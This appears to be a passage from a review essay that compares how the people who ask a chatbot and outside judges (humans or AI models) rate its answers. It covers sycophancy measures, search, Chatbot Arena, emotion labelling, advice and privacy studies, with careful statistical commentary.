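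Another objection is that the outsider may misunderstand what the asker is trying to do. Someone who describes a quarrel may want a verdict, comfort or help wording a message. In their published response to *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues accept that people use chatbots as advisers, editors, assistants and sources of neutral opinion, and that they expect different amounts of agreement from each. They concede that any single human standard of comparison is therefore imperfect.

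This view affects what counts as sycophancy. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) lists five behaviours that researchers have used to measure sycophancy in personal conversations: affirming the user's feelings, taking their side in moral conflicts, hedging, avoiding direct recommendations, and accepting their framing of the problem. Some of these are often appropriate. A bereaved person who wants sympathy isn't making a mistake by rating a sympathetic answer highly. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, point out that research on sycophancy has not examined how people perceive it.

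Kumar and colleagues found a similar mismatch between what advisers offer and what people want. They asked 148 students which kind of chatbot they would choose for help with a personal problem. Most preferred a friend-like chatbot or an ordinary commercial one to a coach that offered structured guidance. A student who wants company rather than a plan may still understand what a plan offers. But Kumar and colleagues add that giving people what they want isn't the same as improving their wellbeing.

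### Facts, welfare and liking

Part of the dispute arises because one rating can cover several kinds of judgment. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to leave her job and open a bakery, and asks for a resignation letter in case she does. The chatbot tells her how much notice she must give, advises her to leave, and drafts the letter.

Her contract and the law determine the notice period, whether or not she likes the answer. A lawyer would usually judge that part of the answer better than she would, but she knows more than any lawyer about other facts, such as how much she has saved or whether her husband would support the plan. Judging which facts the answer should include is harder, because that depends partly on what she is trying to decide.

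Whether she would be better off with a bakery depends partly on predictions about her income and working hours, which somebody who has run a bakery may make better than she can. It also depends on what being better off means. If it means getting what she wants, experts can correct her only about how to get it. If some things, such as health or close friendships, are good for people whether or not they want them, an outsider could be right that the bakery would harm her even if she never agreed. Few people hold either position without exceptions. Most would let an adult risk her savings, but would not consider a diet plan good advice just because a teenager recovering from anorexia was pleased with it.

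A compromise is to judge advice by what the user would think of it if she were well informed. This allows criticism of her rating without replacing her aims with an expert's. It works well for sycophancy. PRISM participants said it was very important for a chatbot to be factual, so many people would probably think less of a supportive reply if they learned that the chatbot would have supported anyone. In that case, their first rating was too high by their own standards.

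This informed opinion is hard to measure. Researchers could ask her again a year later, when she would know how the bakery had done. But the bakery's success would depend partly on luck, so her later rating may reflect the outcome more than the advice. She also wouldn't know how things would have gone if she had kept her job. Having given it up, she might be reluctant to admit that the advice was bad.

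The tone of the letter is mostly a matter of taste. If she prefers a brisk letter to a warm one, a stranger's preference for the warm one is not evidence that she is wrong. The same applies to a poem she wants for herself. Some people would object that experienced readers notice qualities others miss, and that a beginner may come to share their opinion. That is a good reason to listen to a critic, but it does not justify giving her a poem she dislikes.

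Creative work often has an audience other than the user. A manager will read an employee's letter, and guests will hear a wedding toast. How they will react is a question of fact, and an outsider may predict it better than the writer. The employee might still choose a brisk letter after learning that it would annoy her manager. An expert can tell her the likely consequences, but whether to accept them depends on what she cares about.

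Advice about a conflict also affects someone who had no part in the conversation. The woman's bakery is mainly a risk to herself, but in a quarrel, a reply that pleases the asker may mean the friend never gets an apology. So even someone who thinks people should have complete authority over their own lives has reason not to judge this kind of advice only by the asker's rating.

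## How far outsiders' ratings depart from those of the person who asked

Few studies have shown the same answers to the person who asked and to somebody else. Most of them report how often the two agree, but measuring the gap between askers and outsiders also requires knowing how often two outsiders agree with each other. If an outsider agrees with the asker 70% of the time, there is no gap if two outsiders also agree 70% of the time, but a large one if they agree 90% of the time. Separating taste from noise also requires having the same person rate the same answer more than once, as explained with the variance model. These studies tend to include only one of these two checks, or neither.

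### People judging their own searches

In *Differences in Search Engine Evaluations Between Query Owners and Non-Owners*, Chouldechova and Mease (2013) asked paid raters in the United States to submit searches from their Google history that they had made for their own reasons, and collected 23,530. Raters then saw a search with two sets of ten results and chose the set they would prefer if they had made the search themselves. Each search went to its owner and five other raters, though many never responded. The researchers did not tell raters whose search they were judging, so owners could recognise their own only from memory.

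In five experiments, the researchers deliberately made one set of results worse. They scored choosing the better set as +1, no preference as 0 and choosing the worse set as −1. Owners had a higher average score than outsiders in all five experiments, by 0.003 to 0.049, and the difference was statistically significant in three.

Even small differences like these can matter to a company testing changes to its search engine, because they affect how many raters it needs. If *m* is the average score and *s* the standard deviation of the scores, showing with 95% confidence that one set is better takes about (1.96*s*/*m*)² raters. Doubling the average score cuts that number to a quarter if *s* stays the same. The table gives Chouldechova and Mease's estimates of the fewest raters needed.

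| How the worse set differed | Owners | Non-owners |
|---|---|---|
| Results ranked 42–50 replaced those ranked 12–20 | 19 | 24 |
| Two results near the top swapped with two near the bottom | 191 | 322 |
| Results ranked 11 and 12 moved up to second and third place | 60 | 60 |
| Result ranked 21 inserted higher up a list of lower-ranked results | 1,381 | 1,545 |
| One word dropped from a long search | 24 | 43 |

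Owners and non-owners preferred the same set on average in all five experiments, so with enough raters either group would have led Google to the right conclusion. The two groups disagreed in a sixth experiment, which tested a real change to Google's search algorithm. Hired raters had disliked the change earlier, but it had looked fairly neutral in data from live users. In the experiment, non-owners disliked it too, while owners were about neutral. A company that relied on non-owners might have rejected a harmless change. Chouldechova and Mease accept that the case is less convincing because they could not publish details of the change.

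Owners may have done better because they knew what they were looking for. They may also have remembered the original results. In three of the five experiments, the better set was Google's own top ten, which owners had probably seen when they first searched. But owners still did significantly better in the experiment with results 12–20, where each set shared only its first result with that list, so memory can't easily explain the difference there. Extra care might explain it, since people may read results more closely when the search is their own, and careless choices pull an average towards zero even when raters have all the information they need.

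The experiments also don't measure how often outsiders disagree with the person who asked, because a difference between averages doesn't show how often two people disagree. If owners and non-owners each prefer set A for 60 searches out of 100 and set B for the other 40, their averages are identical, but they could still disagree on as many as 80 searches if they prefer A for different ones. Chouldechova and Mease had several non-owners' verdicts on many searches, so they could have calculated how often non-owners disagreed with each other as a baseline, but they reported only the averages, and nobody judged the same results twice.

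Chouldechova and Mease describe mixed results from earlier research on search. Voorhees found that comparisons between search systems changed little when someone other than the search topic's author judged the results. Bailey and colleagues found that topic authors agreed more with experts on the topic than with people who were neither authors nor experts. Part of what outsiders lack may therefore be knowledge of the subject rather than facts about the asker.

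The raters also knew that other people would see their searches, and the researchers encouraged them to leave out anything highly personal. The experiments therefore probably excluded many of the searches where an outsider would have known least about what the searcher needed.

### Experts and Chatbot Arena users

On Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing chatbots, the person who writes a request also judges the answers. Visitors see answers from two unnamed models and vote for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so their reputations can't influence it (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026).

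An early study, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), compared AI judges' verdicts with 3,000 of these votes. It defined agreement as the probability that two randomly chosen judges, one of each type, give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. It measured agreement between humans only on a separate set of prepared questions, which 58 people, mostly graduate students, had judged. It therefore had no baseline for how often outsiders agree with each other on the requests that visitors had written.

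*Chatbot Arena* (2024) added that baseline by asking two experts to judge some of the pairs of answers that users had judged. One answer in each pair came from GPT-4 Turbo and the other from a weaker model. The middle column shows users' average agreement with the two experts.

| GPT-4 Turbo's opponent | User and expert | Expert and expert | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 75.3% | 89.8% | 14.5 points |
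| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 78.5% | 79.4% | about 1 point |

Users and experts agreed about equally often in both comparisons, but the last two columns show that the gap was substantial in one and almost absent in the other.

Both gaps are imprecise because each baseline comes from a single pair of experts, and a different pair could easily have produced a different gap. When the opponent was GPT-3.5 Turbo, users agreed with one expert 73.8% of the time and with the other 83.1%. The second expert agreed with users more often than with the first expert.

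The researchers attribute most of the gap to users who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. If they are right, the outsiders disagreed with the askers mainly because they judged the answers better, and knowing more about the askers would not have narrowed the gap. This explanation is less likely to hold for personal advice, where experts often lack facts that the asker knows. Nobody in the study voted twice, so we can't tell how many of the users' votes were slips that they would have corrected.

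### Conversations about feelings and facts

*How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (Numaya, Moriya and colleagues, 2025) compared askers' and outsiders' ratings of longer conversations. Its 39 participants, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, held 314 conversations with GPT-4o or Llama 3.1. In half of the conversations they described an emotional experience of their own, and in the other half they asked about an assigned topic, such as the piano. After each conversation, they rated how much they had liked it on a five-point scale.

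For 96 of the conversations, three other people read the transcript and answered the same questions as if they had been the user. In one conversation, a participant told the chatbot about an exciting move to another part of the country. The participant rated the conversation 1, the lowest score, while the outsiders' average rating was 3.67.

Participants' ratings correlated with the outsiders' average ratings at 0.14 for emotional conversations, which was not statistically significant, and at 0.35 for assigned topics. These correlations don't by themselves show that outsiders are worse at judging emotional conversations than factual ones, because the outsiders also disagreed with one another. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.20 for emotional conversations and 0.11 for assigned topics.

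The baseline shows what to expect if the participant were just another outsider. Treat alpha, written *α*, as the share of the variation in ratings that outsiders have in common. An extra outsider's rating would then have a correlation with the average of the other three of

*α* / √((1 + 2*α*) / 3).

With *α* = 0.20, this is 0.20 / 0.68, or 0.29.

| Conversation | Outsiders' alpha | Expected correlation for an extra outsider | Actual correlation for the participant |
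|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional experience | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Assigned topic | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.35 |

In the emotional conversations, participants' ratings were further from the outsiders' than an extra outsider's would be, and in the factual ones they were closer. This would make sense if outsiders lack facts mainly when people talk about their own lives. But with about 50 conversations of each kind, the actual correlations have margins of error of almost 0.3, so both differences could be due to chance. Outsiders' ratings were a poor guide to what participants liked, but the study doesn't show that this was because participants had been in the conversation. Without repeat ratings, it also can't show how much of the disagreement was noise.

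The same caution applies to the study's main finding, about style. Numaya and colleagues asked participants and outsiders whether the chatbot's way of speaking resembled the participant's. The two groups' answers had a correlation of −0.28 in the emotional conversations and 0.01 in the others. The researchers conclude that participants and outsiders see style differently. However, the outsiders hardly agreed with each other about style either, with alphas of −0.07 and 0.09, so they had little shared view for the participants to differ from.

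### Authors' labels for their own emotions

People are better judges of what they feel than of whether an answer is good, so emotions are a useful test of what an outsider can read from text. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 123 social media users supplied 729 of their own posts and marked the emotions each one expressed, choosing from 27 emotions and "neutral". Six other people then read each post and marked the emotions they thought its author had expressed. Three shared the author's age group, gender and race, and the other three differed on at least two of these. Five AI models did the same task.

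The researchers combined each group's labels by majority vote and compared them with the author's. Precision is the share of the emotions an outsider names that the author also named. Recall is the share of the author's emotions that the outsider finds. The F1 score combines the two and is high only if both are high. All figures are averages across emotions.

| Outsiders | Precision | Recall | F1 |
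|---|---|---|---|
| People similar to the author | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| People different from the author | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| AI models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Even people similar to the authors missed about 70% of the emotions the authors said they had expressed. The AI models did better only because they found more of these emotions. When a model named an emotion, it was no more likely to be right than a person similar to the author.

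Some of the disagreement was between closely related emotions, such as joy and excitement. When Li and colleagues merged the labels into seven broad groups, the F1 scores rose to 0.47 for similar people, 0.45 for different people and 0.54 for AI models. Missing context probably explains some of the remaining disagreement. Many of the posts that outsiders misread came from Reddit discussions, and the outsiders couldn't see what the author was replying to. Another author introduced a pet dove called Toki and labelled the post with love, excitement and optimism, though little in the wording expressed optimism.

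Authors can also be careless. Two of the researchers checked the authors' labels and found that 9.2% had no reasonable justification in the post. They kept these labels because nobody else can verify what an author felt. The study did not ask authors to label their posts again, which would have helped to identify slips.

The study did measure agreement among outsiders, but it used each person's correlation with the average of the others, which can't be subtracted from an F1 score. The researchers also calculated Cohen's kappa for random pairs of outsiders, which would be closer to what is needed, but they report only how closely it followed the correlations. Kappa between authors and outsiders ranged from 0 to 0.45, depending on the emotion. Outsiders were unanimous in about 70% of cases, but mostly because people rarely chose most of the 28 labels. The study is strong evidence that outsiders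 often misread authors, but it doesn't give the size of the gap.

### Predicting likes and dislikes

*UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used conversations from a popular Chinese AI assistant whose users had agreed to share them. Three people with more than three years' experience in customer service call centres read sets of 50 conversations. In each set, half of the answers had received positive feedback from the user and half negative. The annotators judged whether each answer would satisfy the user, without seeing the feedback.

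The three annotators were right in 68%, 74% and 66% of cases, where guessing would score 50%. These results correspond to kappas of 0.36, 0.48 and 0.32. With 50 cases each, the margins of error are about 13 points, so the annotators may have been equally accurate.

It is unknown how much the annotators in this test agreed with one another, so nobody can tell whether the users were unusual or the annotators were inconsistent. The users also did not rate the same answers twice, so the highest accuracy anyone could reach is unknown.

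AI judges made different mistakes from the human annotators. The best of 26 models with no special training, Claude Opus 4.7, was right in 75.3% of cases, but it recognised 89.1% of the liked answers and only 61.5% of the disliked ones. The human annotators recognised 72% to 76% of the disliked answers, and their overall scores imply that they recognised between 56% and 76% of the liked ones. Developers who replaced human outsiders with an AI model could therefore get similar overall accuracy but miss more of the answers their users disliked.

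Hong and colleagues trained an AI model on about 17,000 real likes and dislikes, and it correctly predicted 77.2% of users' reactions, including 72.4% of the dislikes. The model saw only the conversation, so at least that share of the reactions could be predicted without private facts about the user. Models without this training also became more accurate, by an average of 4.54 points, when they were first asked to infer the user's knowledge, goals and mood. This step added no new information, so the gain suggests that outsiders could match askers' ratings more closely by making better use of the conversation, as GPT-4 did in Svikhnushina and Pu's study.

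The test cases may have been easier to judge than ordinary conversations. AI models chose them partly for how clearly the conversation supported the feedback label, which would have excluded many cases where a user disliked an answer for a reason no outsider could see. That would make outsiders seem to agree with users more than they normally do.

The labels may also contain errors. People pressed the dislike button only 65 times in a sample of about 40,000 conversations, so the researchers also looked for signs of dissatisfaction, such as a repeated or reworded question. Such behaviour can differ from the rating a person would give. In *PRISM-X*, the model a person spoke to first or wrote to most was their stated favourite only about 30% to 39% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. A repeated question is probably a clearer sign of a bad answer than a long conversation is of a good one,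 but somebody might also repeat a question because they enjoyed the first answer and want another.

### AI judges with a profile of the user

Outsiders might do better if they knew something about the person who asked. Dong and colleagues tested this in 2024 by giving GPT-4 the profiles of PRISM participants and asking which of two replies each person had preferred. GPT-4 was right 72.8% of the time. Some of its correct answers must have been for pairs where almost anyone would prefer the same reply, so it wouldn't have needed a profile for those.

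GPT-4's ratings of its own certainty also somewhat predicted whether it was right. It was correct in 108 of the 120 cases (90%) where it rated its certainty at 80 or more out of 100, and in 612 of the other 871 (70%). An AI judge might therefore handle the high-certainty cases and leave the rest to users, but only about an eighth of all cases were rated that high.

The PRISM test did not measure how often outsiders agreed with each other. Dong and colleagues did measure this, for people who predicted someone else's survey answers. Two outsiders agreed in about 60% of cases, while the majority prediction of three outsiders matched the respondent's real answer in 63%. A single outsider did somewhat worse than the majority, so outsiders seem to have differed from each other about as much as they differed from the respondent. But these predictions are weak evidence about how outsiders would rate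 an AI system's advice.

*PRISM-X* gave an AI judge, GPT-4o, more information: a participant's demographic details, their description of an ideal AI system, a statement of their values and the full conversations they had just held with four models. GPT-4o then predicted how the participant would rank the models. In a harder version, it held its own conversations in the role of the participant before ranking the models. The researchers compared its rankings with the participants' in 1,855 trials.

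A ranking of four models contains six pairs. Adding 1 to Kendall's tau and dividing by 2 gives the share of pairs that are in the same order in both rankings. The third column lists the approximate results.

| Comparison with the participant's ranking | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order | Same favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0 | 50% | 25% |
| GPT-4o, after its own conversations | 0.11 | 56% | 32.3% |
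| GPT-4o, after reading the participant's conversations | 0.22 | 61% | 40.1% |
| The participant's own ratings | 0.57 | 79% | 68.8% |

GPT-4o did better than chance, but it agreed with participants far less than they agreed with themselves. Its accuracy after reading their conversations did not differ significantly between the four kinds of conversation, including those about emotional wellbeing. It ordered fewer pairs correctly than GPT-4 had in the earlier test, probably in part because the models being rated were more alike. At least three of the four were versions of one small Llama model, whereas PRISM had used 21 models.

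#### What the self-consistency figure means

The researchers got the figure of 0.57 by turning each participant's ratings of the four conversations into a ranking and comparing it with the ranking that the participant gave in the same session. Participants could remember one when giving the other, which would make them look more consistent than they would in a retest a week later.

On the other hand, ranking and rating are different tasks. A participant might rate two models almost the same because the difference barely matters, and a small slip of the slider would then reverse their order, making the participant look less consistent. Without a proper retest, we can't tell which effect was larger.

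The researchers treat self-consistency as the upper limit for an AI judge, but the true limit may be higher. Participants' two rankings put about 21.5% of pairs in opposite orders. If the two rankings depart independently from the person's settled opinion, each differs from it on about 12% of pairs. A judge who knew the settled opinion would then agree with a participant's ranking on about 88% of pairs, for a tau of about 0.75. The limit would be lower if memory made the two rankings more similar, because they would then understate the noise in people's opinions.

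GPT-4o was the only outsider in the experiment, so the difference between 0.22 and 0.57 also doesn't measure the gap between askers and outsiders. Some of it could come from differences in taste that would separate any two people, and some from facts that participants knew and GPT-4o didn't. GPT-4o still favoured the models it saw first, though less than when it held its own conversations. It ranked the first model best 33.8% of the time and the last one best 15.0% of the time. Having a few human outsiders rank the same conversations would have shown how much of the difference was specific to the AI judge.

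#### Agreement on which models are best

GPT-4o's mistakes about individuals mostly disappeared when the researchers combined all the trials. The four models' overall scores based on its rankings had a correlation of 0.99 with those based on participants' rankings. Svikhnushina and Pu found much the same pattern with human outsiders.

Averaging removes errors that are as likely to help one model as another, but not errors that consistently favour the same model, and a correlation across only four models can hide these. GPT-4o, acting as the judge, agreed with participants that the two fine-tuned models were better than the other two, but it ranked the pooled model above the personalised one, while participants did the reverse. Participants' preference between those two was so slight that the reversal may be chance. Still, whether personalisation improves on pooled training was one of the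 experiment's main questions, and relying on the AI judge would have given the opposite answer.

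## Which kinds of request produce the most disagreement

Two readers will probably disagree more about a poem than about the boiling point of water, but it is less obvious that they will disagree more about poems or advice than about, for example, an explanation of inflation. Few researchers have had the same people rate answers to several kinds of request, and results from separate studies are hard to compare.

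How often raters agree depends on both how much people differ and how far apart the two answers are in quality. The table is based on a model in which a rater's preference between two answers is the difference in their shared quality plus a personal part, made up of taste and noise, that follows a bell curve. The quality difference is given in standard deviations of the personal part.

| Difference in quality | Raters who choose the better answer | Chance that two raters agree |
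|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 57% |
| 1 | 84% | 73% |
| 2 | 98% | 96% |

A factual question often gets one right answer and one wrong one, so most raters would agree and the question would fall near the bottom of the table. Two competent poems would be near the top because neither is clearly better. Agreement could therefore be 96% for the factual question and 57% for the poems even if tastes varied equally in both cases. Low agreement about creative writing does not show that raters' tastes are unusually strong.

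### Open-ended requests

Jiang and colleagues' 25 votes per pair are part of Infinity-Chat, a dataset of real requests to ChatGPT. The AI model GPT-4o sorted the requests into 26,070 open-ended ones, which allow many good answers, and 8,817 closed-ended ones. It then gave each open-ended request one or more labels, so the shares below add up to more than 100%.

| Category | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
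| Creative content | 58.0% | A joke about electric vehicles |
| Concept explanation | 23.6% | The benefits of hardwood floors |
| Skill development | 23.5% | How to make a zombie game |
| Problem-solving | 19.3% | How to code an online forum |
| Brainstorming | 15.2% | A smartwatch feature for older people |
| Recommendations | 11.0% | A three-day plan for Osaka |
| Personal advice | 4.1% | Whether to help pay for a girlfriend's house |
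| Decision support | 2.2% | New Zara trainers or used Adidas ones |

The researchers chose 50 open-ended requests and recruited 2,296 people through Prolific to judge the answers. For each request, 25 people rated each of 15 answers from 1 to 5, which gave 18,750 ratings. For each request, 25 people also compared each of ten pairs of answers, saying whether one was much better, one was slightly better, or the two were similar, which gave another 12,500 judgments. The people who had originally written to ChatGPT took no part.

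Raters often disagreed. The entropy of their votes on each pair tended towards the high end of the range, and on some pairs the votes were split almost equally among all five options. On other pairs raters came close to consensus, even though every request was open-ended.

High entropy can overstate disagreement about which answer is better. If 13 people call one advertisement much better than another and 12 call it slightly better, the entropy is about 1 bit, although all 25 prefer the same advertisement. Votes for "similar" also raise entropy when the other raters have a preference. Guessing raises it too. By a rough calculation, 25 people choosing among the five options at random would produce an average entropy of about 2.2 bits, close to the maximum.

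The choice of answers also affected the result. Jiang and colleagues grouped the answers from dozens of AI models into 15 clusters per request and took one from each, so raters saw more varied answers than a user normally would and had more to disagree about. But the models ranged from very small to very large, and obvious differences in quality would have made agreement easier.

#### What Infinity-Chat can't compare

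The researchers did not collect ratings for the closed-ended requests, so Infinity-Chat cannot show that open-ended requests cause more disagreement. One closed-ended request asked for an email thanking Kathy for her quick reply and confirming that her invoice had arrived. Ratings of several such emails would have shown, for comparison, how much people disagree about writing when the content is already settled.

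Jiang and colleagues report entropy for the whole set of rated answers, not by category. A breakdown by category would be of little use for studying advice anyway. If the 50 requests had the same mix of categories as the full dataset, only about two would ask for personal advice and one for help with a decision. The category labels are also imperfect, since people who checked them agreed with GPT-4o 74.7% of the time.

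The dataset also leaves out many of the requests in which people explain their circumstances, because the researchers kept only requests of 15 to 200 characters. In English, 200 characters is about 35 words, which is enough to ask for a joke or a slogan but usually too short to describe a family quarrel.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) disputes the claim that AI models give very similar answers to open-ended requests, but does not examine the human ratings.

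#### AI judges and disputed answers

Jiang and colleagues also compared people's average ratings with scores from AI judges. They report that the two matched much less closely on answers that divided people, but the result depends on how they measured disagreement. The table shows the correlation between these scores and ratings for all 750 answers and for the most disputed ones by each of three measures of disagreement.

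| Measure of disagreement | All 750 answers | 120 most disputed | 60 most disputed | 30 most disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.305 | 0.287 | 0.276 | 0.070 |
| Share of raters outside the largest group | 0.305 | 0.338 | 0.281 | 0.188 |
| Disagreement corrected for chance | 0.305 | 0.278 | 0.326 | 0.316 |

When disagreement is measured by entropy, the correlation hardly changes until only the 30 most disputed answers remain, and the margin of error is then about 0.36. When disagreement is measured with a correction for chance, the correlation falls slightly for the 120 most disputed answers, but it is a little higher for the 60 and the 30 most disputed than for all 750.

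Some drop in correlation would be likely even if AI judges were as good at rating disputed answers as other answers. When 25 ratings are spread evenly from 1 to 5, their average is 3, so the most disputed answers tend to have averages near the middle. Because these averages vary little, the correlation with a judge's ratings falls. The results are therefore weak evidence that AI judges have special trouble with answers that divide people.

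### Requests with one correct answer

Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) compared requests that have one correct answer with requests that have several in *Beyond the Binary*. They took 150 pairs of answers from six datasets, and three annotators sorted the requests into the two groups. The annotators also estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each answer, whichever they preferred themselves. The researchers then tested how closely an existing reward model matched these estimates. The model's training data came from four of the six datasets, so the table also gives results for those four alone.

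| Requests | Pairs | Correlation with estimates | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | 44 | 0.80 | 16 points |
| Several correct answers | 106 | 0.57 | 26 points |
| One correct answer, familiar datasets | 40 | 0.84 | 15 points |
| Several correct answers, familiar datasets | 66 | 0.69 | 25 points |

The model did worse on requests with several correct answers. Part of the difference in correlation arose because more of those requests came from unfamiliar datasets, where the model generally did badly. Within the familiar datasets, the difference in correlation could be due to chance, but the difference in average error stayed at 10 points, so unfamiliar material doesn't explain it.

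A likely reason is that the training data gave one verdict for each pair. A model can learn from this that an answer is clearly better when people would in fact split evenly. Padmakumar and colleagues tried to correct this by having another AI model judge each training pair ten times. They turned its votes into a margin,

*m* = |*v* − *n*/2| / (*n*/2),

where *v* is the number of votes for one answer and *n* the total. A 10–0 vote gives a margin of 1, an 8–2 vote 0.6 and a 5–5 vote 0. They then trained a new reward model on the same data, pushing it to put the preferred answer further ahead when the margin was large. The correlation for requests with several correct answers rose from 0.57 to 0.63, while the one for requests with a single correct answer stayed at 0.80.

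This suggests that reward models can be too confident about subjective requests. It is only indirect evidence of how much people disagree, because the researchers measured the model's errors against three annotators' guesses about other people. The categories are also broader than personal, creative or advice requests, since an essay question and a request for comfort could both have several correct answers.

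In 26 of the 150 pairs, the two answers were paraphrases of each other. People could easily choose differently between two such answers without wanting different things, whatever the request was about.

### Search queries that divide people

Search engines receive the same query from many people, so researchers can compare how much users differ over each one. Teevan, Dumais and Liebling (2008) did this in *To Personalize or Not to Personalize*, using people's ratings of search results and large-scale records of searches. They found that everyone wanted the same thing from some queries but people wanted very different results from others. They also built models to predict which queries would benefit from personalisation, based on features of the query, the results and people's past behaviour.

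One useful measure in *To Personalize or Not to Personalize* was click entropy, which applies the entropy formula to each result's share of clicks. If everyone who searches for a bank clicks on its home page, click entropy is 0. If clicks are divided equally among four results, it is 2 bits.

Clicks are easier to collect than ratings, but they can vary for reasons other than preference. Teevan and colleagues found that variation in clicks correlated with variation in ratings, but that the task, the quality of the results and changes in the results also affected click variation. Somebody planning a holiday might open four hotel pages to compare prices. If every searcher opened the same four, click entropy would be 2 bits even though they all behaved identically. People may also go from page to page because the results are poor, and if a news site replaces its top story every hour, people who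 want the same thing will click on different pages.

The study is good evidence that the benefit of personalisation varies between requests, but it doesn't show that personal subjects divide people most. A short factual query can be more ambiguous than a long personal one that makes the searcher's needs clear. How much a request's wording leaves open may therefore predict disagreement better than its category does.

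### Creative writing

How much people agree about a story may depend on what they are judging. In *CreativeInstruct* (2026), three readers compared five-sentence stories from two versions of an AI model, one with extra training to make its writing more creative and varied. For the 14 prompts whose stories all three readers judged, their average kappa was 0.72 for creativity, 0.42 for diversity and −0.17 for quality.

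The high agreement on creativity may reflect the researchers' choice of models. One model had extra training meant to make its stories more creative, and readers could probably see the difference. They preferred that model for creativity in 70.3% of cases. If the two models had written equally well, readers would have had much less difference in quality to agree on.

With only 14 prompts, a kappa of −0.17 is hard to distinguish from 0, so the readers may have had no shared view of quality. The researchers suspected that the sample was too small and dropped quality from their human comparisons. The study is still a reason not to treat "creative writing" as one kind of judgment, since people could agree that a story is original but disagree about whether they like it.

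Longer stories give similarly mixed results. *Frankentext* (2025) tested stories that AI models had assembled from random fragments of text. When readers judged one story at a time, they gave the same yes-or-no verdicts on relevance and coherence in 67% to 97% of cases. Agreement corrected for chance was sometimes low because most verdicts were the same, so readers would often have agreed by chance.

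Readers also compared pairs of stories. They agreed with one another more than an AI judge agreed with them on every quality they judged. The AI judge's correlation with readers was about 0.41 for plot and for creativity but 0.22 for development. The researchers used different statistics for the two kinds of agreement, so the size of the difference is uncertain. But the result suggests readers shared some standards that the AI judge's choices didn't reflect. Disagreement between an AI judge and one reader is therefore a poor measure of how much readers differ from one another.

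Neither study had the readers request a story for themselves. Someone who asks for a bedtime story may have a particular child in mind, so strangers could agree with one another about the story and still misjudge it.

### Personal advice

For advice, too, agreement depends on how close the answers are in quality. *AdvisorQA* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) collected 10,350 questions from Reddit forums where people ask for everyday advice, such as how to find out a girlfriend's ring size. Each question had an average of 8.9 answers, and forum readers had cast an average of 164 votes on them. The researchers then asked human judges which of two answers had more votes.

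| Who judged | Top answer against second | Top answer against last |
|---|---|---|
| People | 67% | 83% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 54% | 66% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% |

Human judges could usually tell popular advice from unpopular advice, but they were much worse at picking the more popular of the top two answers. Readers may share a standard for advice by which the best answers are about equal, or people with different needs may prefer different good answers.

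Kim and colleagues point out that the top answer received about 71 votes on average and the second about 32. The top answer had 69% of the two answers' combined votes, close to the human judges' 67%. But readers could vote for both answers or neither, and early readers may vote before some answers exist, so the votes don't show that 69% of readers would have preferred the top answer in a direct comparison.

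The questions averaged 75 words, compared with 6 to 11 words in four other question collections, so readers usually knew something about the asker's situation. The human judges may have had trouble because the top answers were equally good, because their tastes differed from the forum's, or because they still lacked important facts. Kim and colleagues did not include a factual forum for comparison. The study also can't show whether the asker agreed with the crowd, because the asker could cast at most one of the many votes on an answer.

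### Requests involving private information

People may also disagree about how an AI system should handle personal details. Wu, Kaushik and colleagues (2025) studied this in *User Perceptions vs. Proxy LLM Judges*, using 90 invented scenarios such as replying to a friend or summarising a meeting. Each came with background material that might include emails, medical details or a credit card number. GPT-5 wrote one reply for each scenario. For each reply, at least five of the 94 participants answered questions about whether it was helpful, whether they would use it and whether it respected privacy.

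Participants called the replies helpful in 87% of cases and said the replies respected their own privacy preferences in 83%. Yet people judging the same reply often disagreed (Krippendorff's alpha = 0.36). In 20% of scenarios, one person was extremely likely to use the reply and another was extremely unlikely to. In 30%, judgments of whether the reply respected privacy norms ran from one end of the scale to the other.

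Participants' explanations suggest that some disagreements reflect different standards for what is private, though people may also have imagined different consequences. One reply included a temporary password in an ordinary email, which two people accepted and others considered unsafe. Another gave children's names in a message to a childcare support group. Three participants objected, while two thought the names were relevant to the request. Everyone had the same background material, so these disagreements are unlikely to come from a fact that only some participants knew.

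Some of the disagreement may have come from careless reading. In one scenario, a woman named Emily asked for job-hunting tips, and GPT-5's reply instead discussed somebody else's interview. One of the five participants didn't notice. No participant judged the same reply twice, so the study can't show how often people would have changed their own verdicts.

Wu and colleagues did test five AI judges repeatedly, and these were much more consistent. Agreement among the judges had an alpha of 0.78. GPT-5 gave the same helpfulness rating in all five runs for 72% of scenarios, while participants all agreed in only 6%. All five AI judges called the reply to Emily helpful, so their agreement did not mean they were right. Their consistency also suggests that repeated votes from AI models, like those Padmakumar and colleagues used to estimate disagreement, could miss much of the disagreement among people.

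The participants judged the replies by their own preferences, but they were not in the situations themselves. Someone with a real childcare problem would know whether the support group already knew the children's names. The study also had no scenarios without private information for comparison, so its alpha of 0.36 does not show that privacy makes people disagree more.

### Comparing kinds of request

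Alpha depends partly on the answers and questions in a study. The 0.36 for privacy-sensitive scenarios is higher than the figures Numaya and colleagues found for ordinary conversations with a chatbot. Their study is a better test of the claim that personal requests divide people most, because it used the same question for two kinds of conversation. Outsiders disagreed slightly more about the factual conversations than about the emotional ones, which contradicts that claim. But only 96 conversations had outsider ratings, and people rated how much they liked a whole conversation, which could depend on many things besides the facts.

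The same study is the only one that estimates the gap between askers and outsiders separately for personal and factual conversations. Its estimates suggest a gap only in the emotional conversations, and even that could be due to chance. The comparison of Chatbot Arena users with experts mixed many kinds of request, so it doesn't show which kinds produce the most disagreement.

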